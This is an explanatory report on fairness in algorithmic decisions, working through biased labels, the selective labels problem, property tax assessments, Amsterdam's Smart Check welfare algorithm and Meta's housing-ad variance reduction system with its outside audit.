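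Which criterion works depends on what is wrong with the records. If some of B's successes are randomly recorded as failures, the ideal rule's true positive rate stays the same, but its false positive rate rises because it accepts many people who appear to have failed. The ideal rule therefore violates equalized odds. To satisfy equalized odds in the example, the company has to accept a third of A's low applicants and turn away one in 18 of A's high applicants, so that it treats A as badly as it appears to treat B.

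Blum and Stangl judged demographic parity inadequate, with good reason when people are missing from the records. Suppose half of each group would succeed and a perfect rule accepts exactly those people. If half of B's successes are missing, this rule accepts half of A's records but only a third of B's, so it fails parity. When the records are complete and only the labels are wrong, the rule still accepts half of each group. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma and Deshpande, 2023) gives exact conditions under which parity also recovers the ideal rule, and the company in the example meets them.

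| Criterion | Can it recover the ideal rule if some of B's successes are missing? | And if they are recorded as failures? |
|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Yes | Yes |
| Equalized odds | Yes | No |
| Demographic parity | No | Yes |

Another remedy is to give B's recorded successes more weight. Blum and Stangl prove that this can correct either fault alone, but it can fail when both occur. Suppose 100 of 400 people in B would succeed, the same 25% as in A. If the records omit 200 of B's failures and mislabel 50 of its successes, they contain 50 successes among 200 people, which is still 25%. The method therefore changes nothing, even though half of the people in B who should be accepted are recorded as failures.

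These results require a clear gap between strong and weak applicants, so that moderate distortion does not change who belongs on which side. Sharma and Deshpande remove this requirement by letting the rule decline to decide unclear cases, for a penalty. Equal opportunity can then recover the right decisions for everyone else. They also warn that recovery can fail when bias enters repeatedly. In the example, if supervisors hid half of B's successes and a later review hid half of the remainder, 75% would be hidden, which is the limit. A third round would make rejecting everyone the best fit.

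The most restrictive assumption is that the ideal rule already satisfies the criterion on correct records. For Blum and Stangl, this follows from assuming that groups have equal base rates. They accept that this assumption is not always realistic, but give the example of crimes that groups commit at similar rates even though police arrest their members at very different rates.

### What each criterion assumes about the world

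In *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) distinguish the qualities an institution cares about (the construct space) from what it can measure (the observed space). For example, a college may want to admit students with grit but have only a questionnaire score. Whether its decisions based on that score are fair depends on the applicants' actual grit.

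Friedler and colleagues describe two assumptions that could connect people's real qualities to the measurements of them. The first, "what you see is what you get", is that measured differences between people closely match the real ones. The second, "we're all equal", is that the groups are alike in the qualities that matter, so any large measured difference between them comes from the measurement or from the conditions that shaped it. They show that guaranteeing similar treatment for people who are really similar requires the first assumption, while methods for removing differences between groups rely on the second.

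This explains part of the disagreement about fairness criteria. Someone who asks for demographic parity on grounds of accuracy assumes that the groups are equal, while a lender who offers calibration as proof of fairness assumes that the recorded label is right. Both assumptions are extremes, since groups can differ while the records exaggerate the difference. Equal opportunity doesn't fit neatly with either assumption, because it uses the recorded label but, as the example shows, can work even when that label is badly biased, if the errors are random within the group.

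According to *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018), institutions usually cannot measure the true target, so they have to assume one view or the other. The hospital study is an exception because its laboratory results, though an imperfect measure of need, were independent enough of spending to show that cost was a bad substitute.

### Accuracy measured against faulty labels

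Researchers usually test a fairness method on records from the same source as its training data. If the labels are biased, the test is biased in the same way, and a method that corrects the bias appears to make mistakes. Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019) demonstrated this with simulated labels in *Unlocking Fairness*. They created correct labels that were independent of group, corrupted some of them, and trained models on the corrupted version with varying emphasis on demographic parity. Fairer models were less accurate when measured against the corrupted labels but more accurate when measured against the correct ones.

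The simulation assumes that the groups are equal, so its results show what follows from that assumption but are not evidence for it. The assumption still did not guarantee the result, because a rule that decides at random is also fair. Wick and colleagues point out that enforcing fairness could reduce accuracy if the groups really differ, and they leave practitioners to judge which case applies.

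Wick and colleagues also simulated a biased selection of people. According to *How to be fair?* (2024), their results show that a common form of reweighting corrects selection bias but not biased labels. Reweighting may therefore be less reliable in practice than in the proof by Blum and Stangl.

*ABCFair* (2024) found the same reversal in real data about school performance, which include both a biased and an unbiased label for each pupil. Methods that offered the better trade-off on the biased labels did worse on the unbiased ones, so a researcher who chose a method by the usual test would have chosen badly. Few data sets have both kinds of label, so it is hard to know how often this happens.

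### When nobody sees the outcome

Many records lack labels for the people who matter most. A bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan, and a court learns whether a defendant would reoffend only if it releases them. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. Unlike the supervisors' errors, it arises even if every recorded outcome is correct.

Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, simulated lending with the credit scores that Hardt and colleagues had used. A new bank makes a profit if at least 70% of its loans are repaid, but does not know how likely repayment is at each score. It starts with a cautious cut-off, records who repays, and trains a model on the results. When the first cut-off was 650 or higher, the model's decisions were almost useless. Collecting more data with the same cut-off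 would not have helped, because the data would have included no one below it. These decision rules still satisfied equal opportunity, so a fairness audit alone would not have revealed the failure. Lower starting cut-offs could lead to almost the best possible profit, with a smaller gap between groups than under the most profitable rule.

Repeated retraining does not solve the problem by itself. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that if the first rule is too strict and no update approves anyone the previous rule would have refused, the bank will never reach the best rule. The company in the example would have the same problem. Once it rejects everyone in B, it collects no more outcomes for that group and cannot discover its mistake.

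Their solution is to approve some people at random. Each kind of applicant only needs some chance of approval. Deciding every case by coin flip would provide complete information but would be too expensive for a bank and unethical for a court. The analyst weights each approved person by one divided by their probability of approval, so someone who had a 5% chance counts as 20 people.

*Don't Throw it Away!* (2022) notes that such estimates vary widely when the probability of acceptance is small. If the company accepted 5% of B's 300 high applicants, it would see about 15 outcomes. With a true success rate of 80%, the estimate would typically be off by about 10 percentage points. With 150 outcomes, the typical error would be about three points. The company has to accept some extra failures to get this information. Random acceptance also does not correct false records, so the company gains nothing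 if the supervisors keep recording B's successes as failures.

### Property tax assessments

US counties tax homes in proportion to their assessed value, which is supposed to equal the market price. But assessors know less about each home than its buyer and seller do, so their estimates stay too close to the local average and tend to be too high for cheap homes and too low for expensive ones. Owners of cheaper homes, who are more often non-white, therefore pay a larger share of their home's market price in tax.

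Smith and colleagues studied this using 26 million single-family home sales from 2018 to 2023 in 2,844 of the country's 3,007 counties. They measured accuracy by the average percentage difference between assessed value and sale price. One of their measures of fairness is the price-related differential, which divides the average ratio of assessment to price by the ratio of total assessments to total prices. If a $100,000 home is assessed at $120,000 and a $300,000 home at $270,000, the ratios are 1.2 and 0.9, which average 1.05. The total ratio is 390/400 = 0.975, so the differential is about 1.08. Assessments with a differential above 1.03 count as regressive, meaning that they burden cheaper homes more.

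Their first experiment compared two simple models in each of 2,059 counties. One used three features of a home, such as its size and year of construction, and the other used every available feature. The second experiment added public census data about the neighbourhood, such as education, age and income but not race, to counties' existing assessments. It left out states that cap yearly increases in assessments. The researchers trained the models on earlier sales and tested them on the most recent year.

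| | More features of the home | Census data added to current assessments |
|---|---|---|
| Counties tested | 2,059 | 1,619 |
| Significant change in both accuracy and fairness | 908 | 238 |
| Both improved | 907 | 229 |
| One improved and the other worsened | 1 | 9 |

The second experiment is better evidence for policy because it starts from what counties do now. Most counties showed no significant change on both measures, so census data are not a general solution, but where both changed, both nearly always improved. On average, assessments also fell in neighbourhoods where more than about 30% of residents were Black.

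Greater accuracy does not guarantee this. Of two models with the same average error, the one with the smaller squared error is also less regressive as long as its estimates are at least as spread out (with prices on a logarithmic scale). New information about homes usually spreads the estimates out, but appeals can narrow the spread. Suppose a county assesses two homes 10% too high, and only the owner of the expensive one appeals. Correcting that assessment halves the average error, but the owner of the cheaper home now pays a higher rate than the other owner. In Cook County, Illinois, owners in the top fifth by sale price appealed four times as often as those in the bottom fifth.

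The study defines fairness differently from the earlier cases. Both of its measures compare assessments with sale prices, so a perfectly accurate model would also be perfectly fair by either measure. A perfectly accurate loan rule, however, would still violate demographic parity if repayment rates differed between groups. Sale prices can also be biased labels. Smith and colleagues cite research in which appraisers valued homes in majority-Black neighbourhoods up to 23% below comparable homes elsewhere. They argue that moving assessments closer to sale prices would still help owners who now pay too much, but would not remove the underlying undervaluation.

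### Is the trade-off a myth?

In a conference draft, *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI*, Cofone (2025) argues that there is no general trade-off between fairness and accuracy, because accuracy always depends on the label someone chose. For example, a firm may want to know who will work well but use a model that predicts whom it used to hire. Making that model fairer may make it less accurate at predicting the old decisions but more accurate at predicting who will work well.

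The hospital algorithm and the company example support this. The property tax study supports the broader conclusion that accuracy and fairness can improve together, but its gains came from better information, without changing the label or adding a fairness constraint.

Calling the trade-off a "myth" is still too strong, and Cofone in effect concedes this by listing three conditions under which the trade-off is real: the fairness criterion does not itself incorporate accuracy, the label closely tracks the true target, and the label is not biased. He argues that if any of these conditions fails, fairness could improve without any loss of accuracy. The loan example shows that a trade-off can exist even when one of them fails.

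Equalized odds can conflict with accuracy, although Cofone holds that it cannot because it is defined by error rates. It requires equal error rates across groups, which a lender can achieve by predicting worse for one group. In the loan example, equalized odds reduced accuracy from 80% to 70.8% even though the labels were perfectly correct.

Noisy labels do not remove the conflict either. If a clerk reverses 20% of the repayment records at random in both groups, high applicants appear to repay 68% of the time and low ones 32%. The best-fitting rule therefore still approves the high applicants, and parity still lowers true accuracy by 12 points, although the drop looks smaller in the records.

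The trade-off between parity and accuracy may remain even when the label is biased against group B. If the clerk recorded a tenth of B's repayments as defaults, B's high applicants would appear to repay 72% of the time instead of 80%. The bank would still approve them, so the bias would not change any of its decisions, and parity would again lower true accuracy by 12 points. A constraint improves accuracy only if the bias is large enough to change decisions and the constraint reverses those changes.

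The size of the bias is therefore crucial, and it is often unknown. Cofone's main example is the use of arrests to measure reoffending. He cites estimates of how much more likely police are to arrest Black suspects than white ones, ranging from 9% to more than double. He acknowledges in a footnote that, depending on the true figure, a constraint could correct a risk score, undercorrect it or overcorrect it. Obermeyer and colleagues could check medical costs against blood tests, but courts have no comparable measure of crimes that never lead to an arrest.

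## Amsterdam's welfare check and reweighted training data

Amsterdam had a similar problem with labels when it built Smart Check, an algorithm that selected welfare applications for investigation. The algorithm learned from the judgements of city staff, and the city had no independent record of which judgements were right. The city tried to remove bias by reweighting the training records, then used the resulting model on real applications.

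### How Smart Check worked

In Amsterdam, a caseworker screens each welfare application and passes doubtful ones to an investigator, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant to a meeting or visit their home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to a city adviser's figures in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the first screening. It wanted to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of those investigations, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups.

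The model used 15 features, including an applicant's total assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. It left out sex, nationality and age, and the city tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. The city chose a type of model called an explainable boosting machine. As Meuwese, Parie and Voogt (2024) explain in *Hoe ‘algoprudentie’ kan bijdragen aan een verantwoorde inzet van machine learning-algoritmes*, such a model works out a separate score for each feature and adds the scores up:

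total = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₅(x₁₅)

Staff can therefore see how much an applicant's assets, for example, contributed to the total. How the model arrives at each feature's score is still opaque, as Meuwese and colleagues point out. The model gave each application a final score from 0 to 1 and flagged every application above 0.56. According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, one employee then checked whether a flagged application needed investigation, a second investigated it, and a third made the decision.

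The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an audit by investigative journalists at Lighthouse Reports, found that more than half of the training records were labeled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the beneficiary population. The city also admitted that its staff could interpret the label in different ways.

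### Which errors to equalise

The City of Amsterdam's *Fairness Handbook* (2022) gives the city's developers a decision tree for choosing a bias criterion. If an intervention can hurt people, as a fraud investigation can, the tree offers three measures of wrongful flags: their share of everyone in the group, of the people flagged, or of the people who did not warrant investigation. For Smart Check, the city chose to equalise the first of these, the false positive share, across groups. It wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly, and thought that counting errors only among flagged people focused too narrowly on the model's efficiency.

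Lighthouse Reports published figures for the first model. The last two rows below follow from the others.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group (false positive share) | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not warrant investigation (false positive rate) | 25.86% | 43.88% |
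| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged (false discovery rate) | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| Warranted investigation (base rate) | 47% | 60% |
| Flagged, among those who warranted investigation (true positive rate) | 44% | 59% |

The base rates follow from the relation

false positive share = false positive rate × (1 − base rate)

For Dutch applicants, 13.70/25.86 = 53% did not warrant investigation, so 47% did. For non-Dutch applicants, 17.68/43.88 = 40% did not, so 60% did.

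The model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants 29% more often than Dutch ones by the city's measure, and 70% more often by the false positive rate. The city's measure shows a smaller gap because the non-Dutch group contained fewer people whom the model could wrongly flag. Even if the city had brought both groups to 13.70% on its measure, a non-Dutch applicant who did not warrant investigation would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch one. This is a serious weakness in the measure for a city worried about harming people who have done nothing wrong.

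The handbook notes that the false positive share has a practical advantage, since the city can calculate it from the outcomes of flagged applications and the size of each group. To calculate a false positive rate, the city would also have to find out how many unflagged applications were in order.

The handbook's tree also has a branch for developers who don't trust their labels, which leads to counterfactual fairness. The city had reason to take that branch, but it would then have needed a causal model of how nationality affects welfare applications.

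The city tested the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also measured its caseworkers' errors, which institutions rarely do before adopting an algorithm. The caseworkers more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

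### Reweighting the records

The city then tried to remove the bias against migrants by giving some training records more weight than others. The standard formula for this, known as reweighing, comes from the computer scientists Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders:

w = P(group) × P(label) / P(group, label)

The numerator is the share of records that would combine this group and this label if the two were unrelated. The denominator is the actual share. A combination that is rarer than expected therefore gets a weight above 1.

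As an illustration, take 1,000 Dutch and 1,000 non-Dutch applicants with the base rates above. Overall, 53.5% are investigation-worthy.

| | Records | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch, investigation-worthy | 470 | 1.14 | 535 |
| Dutch, not worthy | 530 | 0.88 | 465 |
| Non-Dutch, investigation-worthy | 600 | 0.89 | 535 |
| Non-Dutch, not worthy | 400 | 1.16 | 465 |

In the weighted data, 53.5% of each group is investigation-worthy, so nationality no longer predicts the label. During training, each record's loss is multiplied by its weight. Nationality is not an input to the model, but in the unweighted data, a feature that is common among non-Dutch applicants may predict the label partly because that group has more investigation-worthy cases. Reweighting removes this part of the association. Features that distinguish investigation-worthy applicants from others within each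 group remain useful.

The city tried to correct only the disparity between applicants of Western and non-Western nationality. It raised the weights of Western applicants who were investigation-worthy and non-Western applicants who were not, and lowered the weights of the other two groups, as the formula would.

However, the formula equalises labels, which pushes a model towards flagging both groups at the same rate, and equal flag rates can produce unequal false positive shares. If the first model had flagged 44% of each group with its false discovery rates unchanged, it would have wrongly flagged 17.4% of Dutch applicants and 14.7% of non-Dutch ones, reversing the original disparity.

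The correction seemed to work on the test data. Lighthouse Reports confirmed that Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same false positive share. In the city's internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers at identifying applications that needed extra scrutiny.

### Does narrowing one gap always widen another?

Other disparities grew after the reweighting. The gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants widened substantially. Full-time parents were already more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged, and that gap grew too.

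Lighthouse Reports calls the conflict between criteria mathematically guaranteed, arguing that when base rates differ, reducing the gap in false positive rates will always increase the gap in false discovery rates, flag rates or both. This claim is stronger than the incompatibility theorem, which rules out meeting all the criteria exactly but allows several gaps to narrow together. The city's own figures provide a counterexample. Suppose the results for Dutch applicants stay the same, while the city cancels 41% of the flags on non-Dutch applicants at random and flags 15% of the remaining non-Dutch applicants at random.

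| | Dutch | Non-Dutch, first model | Non-Dutch, after the random changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% | 38.1% |
| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% | 34.0% |
| False discovery rate | 39.6% | 33.3% | 36.0% |

All four gaps in the table shrink. No city should adopt this rule, because it would find only 41% of the non-Dutch applications that warranted investigation, down from 59%. It would also widen a gap outside the table. Among unflagged applicants, the difference between the groups in the share who warranted investigation rises from 12 to 17 percentage points. A more accurate model could have narrowed that gap as well. The larger disparities after reweighting therefore resulted from this particular correction, and the city could have looked for one with fewer side effects.

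### The live pilot

The city piloted the reweighted model on real applications between April and August 2023, though Lighthouse Reports says the pilot began in June. *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering* (Çapkurt, 2025) reports from the city's evaluation that the model scored 1,582 applications and flagged 408 (26%). Applicants could opt out, but nobody did.

The disparities had now reversed. The model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones.

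Accounts of the model's performance conflict. According to Lighthouse Reports, the number of investigations rose, but the applications the model flagged were about as likely to warrant investigation as those caseworkers had flagged. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but the bias analysis was inconclusive. The two accounts may use different counts, since staff could dismiss a flag before a full investigation began. Both comparisons are weak because the model replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot.

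The bias figures also have limits. Data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and gave them only the totals. The city could not recreate its original split between training and test data, and its new figures for the reweighted model did not exactly match those in its bias report. Lighthouse Reports found no sign that anyone had adjusted the numbers.

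### Why the disparities may have reversed

The mismatch between the training data and real applications can explain why the model flagged too many people. Suppose half of the training records warranted investigation but only 7% of real applications do, and that applications of each kind look the same in both datasets. The odds that a real application warrants investigation are then about 13 times lower than its score implies. An application at the cut-off of 0.56 would have only a 9% chance of warranting investigation. To flag only applications with at least a 56% chance, the city would have needed a cut-off of about 0.94. The 7% is the share that caseworkers flagged, so the true share may be different, but Lighthouse Reports also concludes that the cut-off was probably too low.

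A lower base rate does not explain the reversal, though. If the two groups have equal false positive shares when the base rates are 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch applicants, the false positive rate must be about 30% higher for non-Dutch applicants. If the base rate then fell to 7% in both groups and the error rates stayed the same, the model would wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants about 30% more often. It would fail the city's criterion, but in the direction of the original bias. The pilot showed the opposite bias, so something else must have contributed.

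The reweighting may have overcorrected for nationality, since it pushed the model towards equal flag rates. Overcorrection cannot be the whole explanation, because the disparity between men and women also reversed, and the city did not reweight by sex.

The standard for a wrongful flag may also have changed. In the earlier test, experts re-examined old applications with nothing at stake. In the pilot, staff used a six-question checklist to decide whether live applications needed investigation. If they dismissed flags on women or Dutch applicants more readily, the measured disparity would have changed even if the model's behaviour had not. The pilot's disparities matched the direction of the caseworkers' own, which fits this explanation, but the pilot took place more than a year after the test period, and a change in who was applying could have had the same effect. The training data also covered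 only people someone had already chosen to investigate, and reweighting by nationality and label could not make them representative of all applicants.

Chance could plausibly explain the difference between women and men. Suppose half of the 408 flags were wrong and equal numbers of women and men applied. The model would then have wrongly flagged about 112 women and 92 men. Even if it treated the sexes alike, a difference at least this large would occur about 13% of the time. Chance may explain less of the difference by nationality, which Lighthouse Reports describes as substantial.

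The city could have tested some of these explanations by leaving a random half of the applications to caseworkers. If the same disparities had appeared in both halves, the cause would probably have been the applicants or how staff judged them, whereas disparities in only the model's half would probably have come from the model.

### The decision to stop

In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot, and the city council agreed in April 2024 not to develop Smart Check further. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consultancy Deloitte.

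The alderman's stated reason was that the city could not rule out bias "with certainty". Çapkurt objects that nobody can, and that the city should have asked how much bias was acceptable and how to minimise it. The city had chosen what to equalise but had not decided how large a gap it would tolerate, so no result could have passed. If it had set a limit, it could also have worked out how much data it needed. Under the assumptions above, the pilot could measure the gap between women and men only to within about 3.3 percentage points. Measuring it to within 2 points would have taken about 4,300 applications, or roughly a year at the pilot's pace. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months of testing.

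In March 2022 the Participation Council, an advisory body that included welfare recipients, had asked the city to stop because it considered the algorithm disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city responded by removing age and other variables. But the council objected to profiling applicants at all, so neither more data nor equal false positive shares would have resolved its objection. A model can have equal shares and still wrongly flag large numbers of people in every group.

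Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that reweighting by nationality could leave bias against smaller groups, such as migrant women or those in certain postcodes. The pilot was too small to show whether it did. If a tenth of the applicants had been migrant women, the city would have had data on about 158 and, at the same error rate, only about 20 wrongful flags to analyse.

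After the pilot ended, caseworkers again did all the screening. The city's analysis had found them to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, told the journalists that many of de Zwart's concerns also applied to the caseworkers. The city promised a report on caseworker bias but, according to the Pulitzer Center article, postponed it several times.

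## Meta's housing ads and a bias target in a live auction

Amsterdam ended its pilot without deciding how large a gap it would accept. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, settled a US lawsuit over housing ads in 2022 and later agreed with the government on exact limits. Under the settlement, it built a system that measures who has seen an ad so far and changes who sees it next.

### The complaint and the settlement

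An advertiser on Facebook chooses targeting options, which determine who may see an ad. Meta's algorithms then select which of those people see it. In 2019, the US housing department charged Meta with discrimination in both steps, and Meta chose to have a federal court hear the case.

The Justice Department sued Meta on June 21, 2022, in its first case challenging algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act. According to the department's *Justice Department Secures Groundbreaking Settlement Agreement with Meta Platforms*, the complaint alleged that Meta encouraged advertisers to target housing ads by race, sex and other protected characteristics. It also alleged that Meta's Special Ad Audience tool considered these characteristics when finding people similar to an advertiser's existing audience, and that its ad delivery algorithms relied on them too.

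The two sides filed a settlement the same day. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta denied wrongdoing but agreed to pay $115,054, the maximum penalty, and to stop using Special Ad Audience for housing ads. It also had to build a Variance Reduction System (VRS) to make the people who see a housing ad more closely resemble the audience the advertiser selected. The settlement would have lapsed if the parties had failed to agree on numerical targets, but they reached agreement in January 2023.

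### What the target measures

The eligible audience for an ad is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting options and has seen at least one ad of any kind on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. The settlement weights these people by how many ads they saw in that time. An impression is one showing of an ad to one person, so for each group:

eligible ratio = impressions of all ads shown to eligible people in the group / impressions of all ads shown to all eligible people

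delivery ratio = impressions of this ad shown to the group / all impressions of this ad

variance = ½ × Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|, summed over the groups

Variance here means the smallest share of the ad's impressions that would have to go to a different group for the two sets of ratios to match, not the variance of ordinary statistics.

Suppose 5,000 women and 5,000 men are eligible to see an ad. The women saw an average of 600 ads each in the past 30 days and the men 400, so the eligible ratios are 60% and 40%. If Meta shows the ad 750 times to women and 250 times to men, the delivery ratios are 75% and 25%, and the variance is

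½ × (|0.60 − 0.75| + |0.40 − 0.25|) = 0.15, or 15%

To bring it down to 10%, Meta would have to show the ad 50 more times to men and 50 fewer times to women.

At zero variance, the ad takes up the same share of every group's ad impressions, which is a form of demographic parity. Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues at Meta note in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2023) that this could also count as equal opportunity, if people who fit the advertiser's targeting options are considered qualified to see the ad. Either way, the measure cannot detect bias in the advertiser's choice of audience, because it takes that choice as given. The settlement addresses that bias separately by restricting the targeting options.

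Meta takes users' sex from their profiles and estimates their race from surname and postcode, using census statistics. It assigns someone to the most likely group if its estimated probability is at least 50%. This can cause large errors. If an ad reached 100 people who each had a 55% chance of being Black, Meta would count 100 Black viewers, although about 45 of them would probably not be Black.

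### Changing bids without seeing anyone's race

Each time Meta has space to show someone an ad, it holds an auction among the ads aimed at that person. The winner is the ad with the highest total value:

total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is the probability that a person will do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the ad. Meta (2023) acknowledges that people's interests and activity can affect how ads reach different groups, so this rate can skew delivery even when the advertiser targets everyone equally.

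Suppose a landlord bids $10 per click and the ad has a quality score of 0.05. Meta estimates a 3% chance that a certain woman will click and a 2% chance that a certain man will. The ad's total value is 0.35 for the woman and 0.25 for the man. If the best rival ad is worth 0.30 in both auctions, only the woman sees the landlord's ad.

The VRS multiplies the bid by an extra factor. Any multiplier above 1.25 would win the man's auction, and any below 0.83 would lose the woman's. A learned controller chooses whether to raise the bid, using two pieces of information:

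- Whether each group has so far received more or less than its eligible ratio. Meta updates these totals only after a batch of impressions, and adds random noise to protect individuals' privacy.
- A numerical summary of the person's activity on Meta's platforms, which leaves out race, sex and anything derived directly from them.

The controller has to learn whose bids to raise without data on which group each person belongs to. In training, it receives a score for each batch, equal to the number of impressions that went to underserved groups minus the number that went to overserved ones. A score of +20 for 100 impressions means that 60 went to underserved groups, but it doesn't identify which 60. The controller predicts a value for each person and adjusts its predictions until they add up to the batch scores. Over many batches the noise averages out, and the controller learns which patterns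 of activity are typical of each group. It uses these patterns as proxies for race and sex, so it could not correct the imbalance if the activity summaries carried no information about either.

Meta trains one controller for sex and another for race, and raises a bid only if both output that action. Timmaraju and colleagues tested two versions of the system for two weeks in live auctions. The table shows how much each version reduced the share of housing ads with a variance above 10%, compared with ads delivered without the system.

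| | Sex | Estimated race |
|---|---|---|
| Raise some bids, leave the rest alone | 54% | 30% |
| Raise some bids, lower the rest | 76% | 54% |

These are relative reductions. If 40% of ads had exceeded the limit for race, the second version would have left about 18% above it.

The better version seems to hold ads back more strongly than it promotes them. Its multiplier for raising bids moved a housing ad to the top of the auction about 40% of the time, while its multiplier for lowering bids moved the ad to the bottom about 85% of the time. The system would also lower the bid if the two controllers disagreed. A system built this way could narrow a gap mainly by showing the ad less often to the overserved group.

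### The official targets and results

The settlement sets targets for coverage, the share of housing ads whose variance is at most 10%, or at most 5%, so not every ad has to stay within the limit. The U.S. Department of Justice's letter to the court, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc. f/k/a Facebook, Inc* (2023), gives the targets, which rose in three stages during 2023. The consultancy Guidehouse checks compliance every four months, and the last column comes from its *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024). All the figures are for ads with more than 1,000 impressions.

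| Limit on variance | Target, April 2023 | Target, December 2023 | Result, May to August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, at most 10% | 82.6% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, at most 5% | 73.2% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, at most 10% | 72.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, at most 5% | 54.3% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta also met a separate set of slightly lower targets for all housing ads with at least 300 impressions.

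Guidehouse's calculations matched Meta's exactly, but they started from totals that Meta supplied for each ad. To test earlier steps, Guidehouse ran invented data through the process. It found that coverage depended on the 50% cut-off for assigning race, which it accepted because the cut-off is standard practice. It also found that some samples of the eligible audience were smaller than Meta had requested, but calculated that this could not have changed the verdict.

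In *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*, the U.S. Department of Justice said that the system would substantially reduce the variances. Meta's account of the project, *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023), presents it as a way to distribute ads more equitably while respecting privacy. Neither account covers how many people see the ads or what advertisers pay to reach them.

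### An outside test with paired ads

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, bought their own ads to measure both. They ran each ad twice, once labeled as a housing ad, which switches the system on, and once without the label. Real housing ads must carry the label, so they used six other ads: one for a hair product, one for golf, two for universities, one for insurance and one for financial services. Testing each ad with three audiences, separately for race and sex, made 36 pairs. Every ad ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20 and received at least 1,100 impressions.

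Meta reports the region of the people who see an ad, but not their race. Imana and colleagues therefore built audiences from North Carolina's voter records, which list race, taking only Black voters from some regions and only white voters from others. They could then infer a viewer's race from the region Meta reported.

| | Without the system | With the system |
|---|---|---|
| Race: variance below 10% | 0 of 18 | 18 of 18 |
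| Race: variance below 5% | 0 of 18 | 15 of 18 |

Variance by sex was already below 5% in 15 of 18 cases, so the system had less to correct there.

The system therefore did what the settlement required. But when it was on, advertisers paid 12.02% more to reach each person, and because their budgets were fixed, their ads reached 9.82% fewer people on average.

The hair-product ad, which without the system Meta showed disproportionately to Black users and women, provides the clearest evidence of levelling down. In four of its six comparisons, both groups saw less of the ad with the system on. In a fifth, one group saw much less of it, without a matching increase for the other. These are only six comparisons of one ad, but they show that levelling down can happen in practice.

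Imana and colleagues also used this ad to test Meta's voluntary extension of the system to job and credit ads, which Austin announced in October 2023. Black users received 60% to 65% of impressions without the system, 55% to 60% when the ad was labelled as a job or credit ad, and 43% to 44% when it was labelled as a housing ad. The variance for the job and credit labels stayed above 10%, and the settlement sets no targets for those categories.

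### What the experiment cannot establish

The auditors could not see Meta's eligible ratios, so they estimated them by averaging the delivery ratios of all the ads that ran with the system on. This gave 42% for Black users and 58% for white users. The estimate assumes that the system works on average, so the test could have missed an error that affected every ad in the same way. As a partial check, the audience sizes after Meta matched voters to accounts implied 43% and 57%. The check is only partial because these sizes count each person equally, while the settlement weights people by how many ads they see.

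To stop the two copies of an ad from competing, Imana and colleagues showed each to a different audience, and those audiences may have attracted different rival ads. Repeating each test on three audiences reduces this problem but does not remove it. Labelling an ad as housing might also change its delivery in ways unrelated to the VRS. Small, one-day campaigns for other products may not predict the cost of a long campaign for flats, especially since the system took a few hours to have an effect.

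Meta optimised these ads for clicks, but the audit measured the number of people reached, so the 12% increase is not an estimate of what each click cost.

### Meeting the target without widening access

The settlement's formula uses only each group's share of impressions. Suppose women and men each have an eligible ratio of 50%, and Meta shows an ad once each to 700 women and 300 men. It could reach zero variance in any of these ways:

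| | Impressions, women and men | People reached, women and men | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 700, 300 | 700, 300 | 20% |
| Show it to 200 new men instead of 200 of the women | 500, 500 | 500, 500 | 0% |
| Show it again to the same men instead of 200 of the women | 500, 500 | 500, 300 | 0% |
| Stop showing it to 400 of the women | 300, 300 | 300, 300 | 0% |

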